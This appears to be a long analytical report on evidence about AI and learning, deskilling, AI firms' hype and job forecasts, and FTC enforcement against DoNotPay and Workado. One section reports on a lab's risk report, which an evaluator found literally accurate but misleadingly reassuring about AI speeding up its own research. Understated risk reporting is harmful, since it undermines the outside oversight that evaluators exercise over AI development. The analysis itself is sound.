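Contractor and Reyes found six trials that randomly steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor, and in four of them the steering raised later test scores. The gain was 0.18 standard deviations (SD) for the Turkish tutor over the plain chatbot, and between 0.13 and 0.78 SD in the other three. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026), one of those three, reports that guidance on using a course chatbot raised econometrics students' scores in Chile by 0.22 SD. In one of the two trials without gains, students learned no more from a structured tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice stopped some students from pasting in questions but didn't improve their exam results. These trials are better evidence than comparisons of people who chose their own way of using AI. They support the common advice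 to ask AI for explanations, though following it does not guarantee a better result.

Averages across studies are mostly positive. Contractor and Reyes pool 14 other experiments and find a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. For mathematics, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a review that its researchers update as new studies appear, estimates a gain of 0.50 SD after allowing for unpublished results, with a plausible range from zero to 0.72.

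Pooled figures need to be read with care because studies define learning differently. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, includes at least two studies that let students use AI in the exam, so their marks may reflect the AI's ability as much as their own. The reviewers also rated several of the studies at high risk of bias. Even so, the trials now contradict the general claim that AI use harms learning. On average, students in experiments learn slightly more with AI, and losses occur mainly when it does the work they were supposed to practise.

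### What "Your Brain on ChatGPT" measured

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, one of the most widely reported studies of AI and the mind, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity at the scalp while 54 people wrote short essays. Over three sessions, 18 people wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them, which is unsurprising if ChatGPT had written much of the text. The study did not test exam performance or lasting skill.

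Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users and the people who had worked without tools swapped conditions. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start. This result, which involves about nine people, is the main support for the paper's idea of "cognitive debt", a negative effect that remains after people stop using the tool. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the neuroscientist Adam Green offered another explanation, which is that the students were rewriting an essay on a topic they had already tackled, and this may make different demands on the brain. Connectivity also rose in the people who switched to ChatGPT, the opposite of what Green would have expected.

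In the published critique *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a reliable version of the study would need about 159 participants. They say that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they guarded against chance findings, and that the paper reports the fourth session's quoting results in opposite directions in two places. They add that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used nothing. If handing work to a tool created a cognitive debt, the search users should have shown signs of it too.

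News stories greatly exaggerated the results. Chow (2025) used "may" in the headline, *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills*, but Minh-Hoang Nguyen wrote in *New study suggests brain function reduced by LLM use* that the study had found AI to be "rotting our brains". Turner (2026), in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, presents the study as a warning to employers. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) had asked journalists not to use words such as "brain rot", "damage" or "dumb".

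They were right to object, because an EEG taken during a task records brain activity at the time. Someone who takes the lift will have a slower pulse than someone who climbs the stairs, without any damage to the heart. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, since it can mean that a person is thinking inefficiently or feels overwhelmed. Habitual AI use might still have a lasting effect, just as taking the lift every day for years might make a person less fit, but the study did not follow anyone long enough to find out.

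### People who already have the skill

There is much less evidence on deskilling. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), examined records from four centres in Poland where doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The centres had introduced AI to flag suspicious areas on the screen. Before then, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they still performed without AI.

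If the AI caused that drop, patients whose doctors worked without it were worse off than before. But Liu and colleagues class the study among evidence that is largely correlational, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. The patients or the workload may also have changed. The study's AI was also an image detector rather than a language model. An image detector monitors the same screen as the doctor and signals when to look, so doctors may have got used to waiting for a signal. A language model that drafts a report takes over much more of the job, which could make deskilling worse, but it doesn't train doctors to wait for a signal.

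By contrast, Contractor and Reyes report a trial in which Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant and later had them work without it. Senior lawyers did better unaided after using the assistant, while junior ones did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognise good ideas in the assistant's drafts and remember them.

In some other studies, people returned to their original skill level when they stopped using AI. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues in which AI acted as an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, who could do data science while they had it but not afterwards. The consultants were no worse off than before, but the result matters if their employer assumes they have become data scientists.

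None of this shows what happens to someone like the sales manager after several years of delegating. She might lose her eye for an odd figure, or keep it because she reads more reports than she used to write. Her firm could find out by having her write one report a year without the model and comparing it with her old ones.

### The calculator analogy

People who think these worries are exaggerated often compare AI to the calculator. Calculators took over arithmetic, and hardly anyone regrets it, though people may have got worse at long division. The comparison relies on several assumptions about calculators that are true of AI only in some cases.

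One argument is that people can do without the skills they lose. This is true of parts of many jobs. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because anyone can look up the exact syntax. But the AI users did worst on finding faults, and people who supervise AI-written code need that skill. The skills people can do without also change as models improve, and a firm with reliable automatic tests may need fewer people who can find faults by reading code.

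The analogy also assumes that the tool is right. A working calculator doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so its user needs only enough skill to notice a typing error. Language models still make mistakes, and the experiments on cognitive surrender found that people often accept them. The assumption therefore holds best where a program can verify the result.

A calculator leaves the harder part of a problem to the person. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which freed professionals from raw calculation to look for better tax strategies. The Middlebury students who used ChatGPT for explanations seem to have used AI in the same way. But a chatbot can also do the harder part, so users have to choose whether to do it themselves.

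Finally, most people learn some arithmetic before they depend on a calculator. The fraction problems in Liu and colleagues' experiments are close to ordinary calculator work, and people who had copied answers did slightly worse on the next few problems. That is a reason to practise before using the tool, but people who can already do fractions have no reason to avoid it on this account. The senior patent lawyers fit the same pattern. The calculator analogy therefore supports an experienced manager who has a model add up her regional totals, but gives little support to a trainee who has it write every report.

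### Study and learning modes

The labs have responded to these concerns by adding settings for students. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025. OpenAI followed in July with study mode, which asks guiding questions instead of just giving an answer, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). OpenAI said it should help students "learn something — not just finish something". Study mode uses the usual ChatGPT model with extra instructions, which OpenAI wrote with teachers and scientists. Edutopia reports that the OpenAI team agrees that ordinary ChatGPT tends to behave like an "answer machine".

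In OpenAI's randomized trial of study mode, described in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), over 300 college students prepared for exams in two subjects in sessions of about 40 minutes. Some used study mode, and the control group used sources such as Google and YouTube with the AI summaries turned off. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher. In neuroscience, OpenAI couldn't distinguish their results from the control group's, and it mentions technical problems that cut into their study time.

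This supports a claim that study mode can help students prepare for some exams. It can't show that the guiding questions caused the improvement, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT for comparison. Ordinary ChatGPT also produced gains at Middlebury. Trials of other tutors that withhold answers give some reason to expect an advantage, but not every such tutor has beaten a plain chatbot. OpenAI is well placed to run a simple test of study mode against ordinary ChatGPT.

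A student can also leave study mode off. The students most likely to use it may be those who would have asked good questions anyway, while someone with an essay due at midnight has little reason to. Teachers can't easily prevent that. Maya Barzilai, who teaches at Barnard College and forbids AI for homework, calls proving that students have used AI "a losing battle" in Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026). OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. That would reach more students, but it could annoy a manager who just wants a report.

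OpenAI acknowledges that one exam can't show whether gains last, and has developed a set of measures that also covers persistence, motivation and memory over time. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* raises suspicion about a company inventing a new measure after mixed results on the usual one. The suspicion is reasonable, but the trials described here also suggest that exam scores alone miss something, since Liu and colleagues measured how often people gave up as well as how often they were right. OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford to test the measures in a randomized trial with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. It says partners can also add exam scores and classroom observations, which would help check its own measures, especially if the students take those exams without AI.

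## Whether the companies exaggerate

The suspicion that OpenAI invented a flattering measure of learning is part of a broader charge that AI companies sell their products with hype. Critics usually argue that the companies gain when people believe their products are powerful, that their claims go beyond the available evidence, and that even their warnings about AI help to sell it, because a weak product couldn't be so dangerous.

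### The people who make the charge

Hardly anyone disputes that the labs have a motive to exaggerate. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for trillion-dollar share offerings. He argues that such bets pay off only if people bring AI into all of their thinking, at work and at home. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) answered talk of a bubble by pointing to real income, such as Microsoft's $10 billion of AI revenue in 2024. Customers evidently want the products, though this may be partly because of what the companies say.

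The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the most sweeping version of the charge in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a loose collection of technologies, and describe language models as machines that extrude synthetic text with no understanding behind it. They argue that the software can harm workers without doing their jobs well, because a manager who believes the sales pitch, or finds it convenient, can cut staff or turn skilled work into the worse job of correcting a machine's output. They also see people who promise an AI paradise and people who fear an AI catastrophe as part of the same movement, since both assume that the machines will become enormously powerful.

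People often quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, in support of the same charge, but their view is different. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024) they criticise most harshly the software that claims to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They accept that generative AI is a real advance but say companies oversell it. They also made the bar exam objection described earlier. CFG quotes their remark that lawyers don't answer exam questions all day, and their suspicion that GPT-4 had seen some of its test questions in training. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades because factories had to reorganise around it. A lab could therefore be right about what its model can do but expect it to affect jobs much too soon.

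Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, faulted the critics instead. In a 2021 essay he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated account of a technology's power but predicts horrors where the seller promises benefits. His targets were mostly academics and journalists. The news stories that said ChatGPT was rotting people's brains are a good recent example, because they attributed to the product an effect that nobody had measured. Other writers have since made a similar complaint about the companies' own warnings.

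The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Bender and Hanna's view than with Narayanan and Kapoor's. One can still call November's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis extruded text, but that description no longer gives any reason to expect the text to be worthless. But Bender and Hanna's point about managers doesn't depend on the description, and a firm can dismiss people on the basis of a demonstration.

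### Predictions about office jobs

Job forecasts are a useful test of the second premise because some include numbers and dates. They are also claims about replacing human thinking on a large scale, since a company that expects its models to replace analysts expects them to do the analysts' thinking.

The best-known forecast is from May 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. Because Amodei said "could", the forecast is hard to refute, but few people who heard it would have thought he meant a remote possibility. He presented it as a warning that governments and other companies were failing to give.

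Altman's statements were less exact. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In July he told a Federal Reserve conference that some kinds of jobs, such as customer support, would disappear entirely. But OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said in June 2025 that the company had no evidence for Amodei's figure.

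Both chief executives then softened their message, according to Open Forum's article *AI 'nothingburgers'* (May 2026). The article links the change to their companies' plans to sell shares, though that would be an odd time to play down a claim that attracts investors. It doesn't quote the new statements, so it is poor evidence of how much either man softened his message. In January, Amodei still stood by his warning in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

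By September, Anthropic was describing three possible levels of disruption to the US job market instead of making one prediction, as Jassem (2026) reports in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. The title gives a period of four years for the possible loss of one job in five. That figure may be no milder than the earlier "half", because it covers all white-collar jobs and "half" covered only entry-level ones. The two would be equal if 40% of white-collar jobs were entry-level, and if the true share is lower, the new figure is larger. The more important change is that Anthropic, by publishing three scenarios, has told readers it doesn't know which to expect.

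### What has happened to employment

The most recent evidence that white-collar work is shrinking comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises the report. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report estimates that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual figure of about 31.9 million.

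The gap comes mostly from employers not hiring these workers rather than dismissing them, which is why it doesn't show up as a jump in unemployment. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% lower in the year to June 2026 than its average since 2021. The share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

Irwin and Brown repeat the researchers' caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports that caution, because the decline began in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, when the models could do far less office work than they can now and few firms had reorganised around them. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that growth would have continued at the old rate.

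Even if AI caused the entire gap, the loss would be well short of Amodei's figure. If a quarter of white-collar jobs are entry-level, there would be about 8.4 million of them on the old trend, and half would be 4.2 million. If all 1.5 million missing jobs were entry-level, they would make up about 36% of that 4.2 million.

Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation are among the main partners of RAISE US (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). These companies might benefit from a report that makes AI look powerful enough to eliminate 1.5 million jobs, but they could equally have preferred one that found no harm. Comparing the report with work by people who have no such partners is more useful than guessing at the companies' motives.

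*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares new graduates by how exposed their subjects are to AI. Among the most exposed, the share who had work at first fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries. These losses are serious for the people affected, and they fall on the group that Amodei named, but most of these graduates still found jobs.

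Other research finds little or no effect on the number of jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the asset manager Apollo, used records of what people do with Claude to divide 321 occupations into those with high and low AI use. They then compared how each group changed after ChatGPT appeared, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in high-use occupations) − (change in low-use occupations)

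The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the high-use occupations. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. The effect was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and was not significant among top earners, which weakens that explanation because much of the thinking that AI companies offer to take over is well-paid work. Low pay had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, and the end of that rise could produce a similar pattern.

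A May 2026 study from the London School of Economics found that remote work predicts the decline in entry-level hiring better than AI does. IBISWorld's *More Degrees, Tougher Odds*, which reports the finding, says remote work makes new staff more expensive to supervise. The two causes are hard to separate, because the office jobs people can do from home are often the ones a language model can help with.

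These results conflict less than they seem to. If the sales manager fills a vacancy with an experienced analyst instead of a trainee, employment in the occupation stays the same while a graduate goes without a job. A study of graduates would find a loss that a study of whole occupations would miss. Edlich and Slok's data also stop in 2025, before agents could reliably do long pieces of office work. The research supports the claim that AI is probably making it harder to start an office career, but not the claim that half of those first jobs are disappearing. About 63% of employed US graduates aged 22 to 27 still worked in professional, managerial, business or financial occupations in 2026, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*.

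### Forecasts that have come due

Amodei's job forecast has more than three years left to run, so nobody can yet call it false. Several others have reached their dates.

| Forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Largely missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Late, but close to true inside Anthropic by August 2026 |
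| Altman, June 2025: systems that work out new insights will probably arrive | 2026 | Correct |
| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2026 to May 2030 | Still open, with no sign of it at the early end |

Programmers were using AI agents by the end of 2025, but the best agent in the October 2025 test on freelance projects completed only 2.5% of them. That result gives little support to the claim that agents were joining the workforce.

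Critics mocked Amodei's forecast about code when its first deadline passed. He had also said that AI might be writing essentially all code by March 2026. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That may be somewhat less than the 90% he forecast, and a company that builds coding models is not a typical employer. He was roughly right about the direction of change and AI's ability to write code, but his timing was off by up to a year even for his own company.

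The proofs and research calculations of 2026 bear out Altman's forecast about new insights, which looked like salesmanship to many people in June 2025. They also bear out one part of a longer forecast by Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that what he calls powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. His definition, which *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats, includes proving unsolved theorems. It also includes doing everything a person can do through a computer, more skilfully than the most capable humans in the world. No published test comes close to showing that AI can do this.

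So the executives have been better at predicting what models would be able to do than how soon this would change workplaces, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Most of the failures in *AI 'nothingburgers'* are also of this kind. In 2023 the educator Sal Khan said that Khanmigo, a tutor built with OpenAI's support, would revolutionise education. Three years later he called it a "non-event" for many students. The tutor was designed to withhold answers, and Open Forum reports that students didn't engage with it.

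Some AI promotion misleads by omission. Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* discusses a widely read post by Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells AI writing software. Shumer wrote that he describes what he wants, leaves for four hours and returns to finished work that needs no corrections. This is a very plain claim that AI can replace human work, and it may be an honest account of his own projects. Techdirt criticizes him for mentioning none of the harm the industry does, such as its pollution. Readers would also need to know how he determined that the work needed no corrections.

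### Warnings as advertising

Anthropic's film *There's Hope in Hard Questions*, from July 2026, is the clearest case of an AI lab using fear in an advertisement. It is part of the "Keep thinking" campaign (shots, *Anthropic prompts hope for the future*), and *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it ran during a World Cup quarter-final. The film opens with a burning house. One voice asks whether AI can be trusted, over footage of software scanning the faces in a crowd. Another asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. A third asks what work would mean if AI took almost all of the jobs (Fast Company Middle East, *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions*). The questions turn hopeful about halfway through.

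Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) lists the worries of people the company says it spoke to, including the fear that AI might weaken people's ability to think for themselves. Anthropic asks the public for more questions and promises to report what it does about them and where it falls short.

People attacked the film for very different reasons. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* observes that the head of a rival company isn't the most neutral judge, and Altman had himself signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A popular post mocked the company for raising the question of stopping a dangerous superintelligence and then showing 300 gravestones for half a second. The joke works both for people who think the danger is invented and find the graves manipulative, and for people who think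 it is real and find half a second insulting. Viewers' comments ranged from "dystopian marketing slop" to "profoundly beautiful", and one pointed out that "keep thinking" is a strange slogan for a product that saves people from having to think.

The film shows almost nothing of what Claude can do. Its images imply that AI may become powerful enough to need restraint, and that Anthropic is the company to trust with restraining it. Landymore interprets the film as an attempt to look like the good guys of the industry. On that reading, it promotes the company's character more than the product's power, and readers can test the claim about character by checking whether Anthropic keeps its promise to report on itself.

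The theory that fear sells became more popular in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Coxon added that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replied in October, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He argued that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whatever the speaker intends.

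Techdirt also argues that talk of killer machines diverts attention from criticism the industry would rather avoid. The "hard questions" project only partly fits this argument, because its website also covers data centres' use of resources, job losses and the effect on children, according to TechRadar. However, the company still chooses the questions and could leave out the ones it likes least.

Serazio supports his view with a study of more than seventy AI commercials, which can show what companies say but not whether a warning makes anyone buy. An experiment could test that by showing some buyers or investors a warning and others an ordinary advertisement, then asking what they would pay. The labs' competitors behave as though warnings hurt sales. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta complained in August that so much of what AI developers say is "filled with doom", a remark that Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless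 AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, takes as a jab at Amodei. That same month, Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI is a big problem, but blamed it more on a general distrust of companies and governments than on any warnings (quoted in Willison, 2026). The theory could still be right about investors, since fear might attract them while repelling customers.

### Replies to the charge

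Many of the warnings are older than the products, which is the strongest evidence that they aren't merely marketing. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided people could control it. Neither man had anything to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, though a suspicious reader could say that he was already preparing the ground for the company.

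Some of the warnings also come from people without shares in a lab. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies current models, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, has worked mainly at a university. Both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But some people who sign such documents are less independent than others. Serazio mentions the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk signed. Musk started his own AI company the same year.

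Some evidence suggests that people inside the labs mean what they say. A reporter who visited Anthropic in 2023, quoted by Willison (2023), found that dread was a dominant theme and compared himself to a restaurant critic whose hosts would talk only about food poisoning. The company had invited him, so he may have seen what it wanted him to see. Even if the staff are sincere, their fears could be wrong.

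A motive to say something doesn't make it false. The charge of hype often relies on this mistake, and a company with every reason to boast about a proof may still have proved the theorem. Motive does affect how much a bare statement is worth to a listener, and a standard rule of probability shows how:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model will transform office work. If a lab would announce this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the announcement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability only to 60%. Now suppose the same person thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab's assistant harms learning, and the lab reports that it does. If the lab would report this 30% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false, the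 report multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability to about 97%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic's publication of Shen and Tamkin's quiz results deserves more weight than a slogan.

Under this rule, the dispute over warnings is about whether fear attracts customers or drives them away. If fear attracts customers, a lab would issue warnings whether or not it believed them, so they are weak evidence. The same warnings are reluctant admissions, and carry more weight, if they lose the lab business. A company's motives don't matter where anyone can check the evidence, as with a computer-verified proof. They matter most for statements about unreleased models, future jobs and the company's internal work, because outsiders have little to go on besides the company's word.

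Claims that people ridiculed have not always turned out to be false. People who dismissed AI's prospects in mathematics, or Amodei's forecast that AI would write most of a lab's code, were more wrong than the executives they mocked. These successes are a reason to examine each forecast separately, since discounting everything the labs say would have led to serious mistakes in 2026. They don't vindicate the job forecast, which rests on assumptions about employers as well as models.

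### A risk report that said too little

Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its own research suggests that the labs do not exaggerate their models' power at every opportunity. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The evaluator METR read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

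The public sentence was literally accurate, because 1.97 is less than 2, but like the mouthwash advertisement, it would lead a reasonable reader to a false conclusion. The difference also mattered in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

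METR had made a similar complaint in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). In both cases, METR thought the company was more reassuring than the evidence justified.

Companies can also benefit from understatement. A lab that has crossed its own warning threshold may face demands for more safeguards or a slower pace, so it has a reason to describe its research cautiously in a risk report and boldly at a product launch. But Anthropic doesn't fully fit that pattern either. Brinsa notes that in September, a month after the report, Amodei named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also credits the company with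 disclosing alarming facts in the report that it could have withheld. Anthropic also gave METR the private version.

METR's own estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. This range is too wide to show that "not yet by a factor of 2" was false, but the estimate supports METR's narrower criticism that the public wording sounded more certain than the private wording.

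News coverage can then drop the qualifications. Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits that the finding is limited to well-defined tasks. Readers can do little to check the figure themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

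## What the law and advertising codes require

Outsiders often can't check an AI company's figures, but advertising law requires the company to have evidence for what it tells customers. In the United States, the main rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission was material and likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, as the media policy group Free Press (2026) explained in comments to the agency. The FTC doesn't need to find a customer who believed a false claim.

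### From an advertisement's words to its evidence

The FTC first considers how a reasonable consumer would understand the whole advertisement, including anything the pictures imply. If the advertisement targets a particular group, such as accountants, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

It then separates factual claims from puffery, vague praise that the law does not treat as factual. "Twice the caffeine of our rivals" is a factual claim, while "the best coffee in town" is puffery because nobody could prove it wrong and no sensible customer takes it as a measurement.

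A factual claim also has to be material, meaning it is likely to affect whether people buy the product or how they use it. A claim that persuades the sales manager to stop reading the model's drafts is material even if she would have bought the model anyway.

An advertiser must have evidence for a claim, known as substantiation, before making it. A company that guesses can break the rule even if the guess turns out to be right. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. When an ad doesn't refer to a particular level of evidence, the FTC decides how much is reasonable by considering, among other things, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing it, and what experts in the field would expect.

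The table applies these steps to three typical phrases.

| | "PhD-level expert" | "Does your research for you" | "Saves an hour a day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely meaning | Its answers are as good as a specialist's | It finds and assesses the sources, so I don't have to | A typical user gains about an hour |
| Fact or puffery | Arguable | Fact, though the important part is implied | Fact |
| Why it matters to a buyer | She may use it instead of paying a specialist | She may stop reading the sources | She can compare the hour with the price |
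| Evidence needed | Comparison with specialists in the fields advertised | Error rates on users' own questions | A trial with typical users, including time spent checking |

"PhD-level expert" is the hardest to classify. When Altman used the phrase at the launch of GPT-5, he added "in anything", and OpenAI could argue that nobody takes such a sweeping comparison literally. But a doctorate is a real qualification, and a company that publishes scores on doctorate-level questions encourages people to read the phrase as a measurement. Context would probably decide, because the phrase is easier to excuse as enthusiasm on a stage than on a page that sells the model for tax advice.

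"Does your research for you" is literally true of any model that searches the web and writes up what it finds, so a dispute would be about the implied claim that the user can rely on the result. Small print warning that AI can make mistakes would be a weak defence if the headline had created a false impression. FKKS's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a law firm's summary of an FTC proposal, reports the FTC's position that a smaller, later disclosure does not cure a prominent misrepresentation.

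The claim about an hour a day is the easiest to test. A company could truthfully advertise that its customers report saving an hour if a survey found that they do. But under the FTC's endorsement guides, such reports imply that other buyers can expect similar results, and people's estimates of their own time savings have proved unreliable. A randomized trial would be safer support for the claim.

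### A "robot lawyer" and an AI detector

The FTC's case against DoNotPay comes closest to addressing a claim that software can replace expert thinking. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the Federal Register's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company promised "ironclad" demand letters and contracts, complaints for small claims courts, and challenges to speeding tickets. It also spoke of replacing the "$200-billion-dollar legal industry".

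The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its documents. The company's website also quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as saying that the robot's abilities were "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer's. Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over World’s First Robot Lawyer* reports that the quotation came from a section of the newspaper's website where high school students post their own writing.

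DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The order, which the FTC finalized in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the legal features. According to the FTC, the order also prohibits the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service can substitute for any professional service.

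The FTC therefore didn't treat "robot lawyer" as a harmless boast, at least when it appeared alongside specific promises about contracts and court papers. The lack of testing was enough, so the FTC didn't have to prove that the documents were bad. By the same reasoning, a company can lawfully advertise a substitute for a professional if it has good evidence. For example, a lab could have lawyers grade a random sample of its model's contracts without knowing who wrote them. But the case ended in a settlement rather than a court ruling, and the order binds only DoNotPay, so another company could still argue that its slogan is puffery.

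Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell with over 98% accuracy whether a person or a machine had written a text, across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the FTC's analysis of its case against the company in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model only for academic writing, and that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general content, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

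The FTC's order against Workado became final on 28 August 2025, according to FKKS's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). It bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without what the FTC calls competent and reliable evidence. Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the meaning of that standard is still developing for AI products and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

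The FTC's allegation against Workado is similar to the complaint about construct validity. A high score on academic essays is no evidence about performance on blog posts, just as one on questions in three sciences is no evidence about "anything". A lab that reports its score on a named mathematics benchmark avoids this problem because it claims only what it measured. The risk begins when the lab advertises the score as a general claim about what customers can expect.

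### The FTC's change of direction

The FTC announced the DoNotPay case in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of cases about deceptive uses of AI. Such cases continued under the Trump administration, including the one against Workado. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total to settle allegations that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

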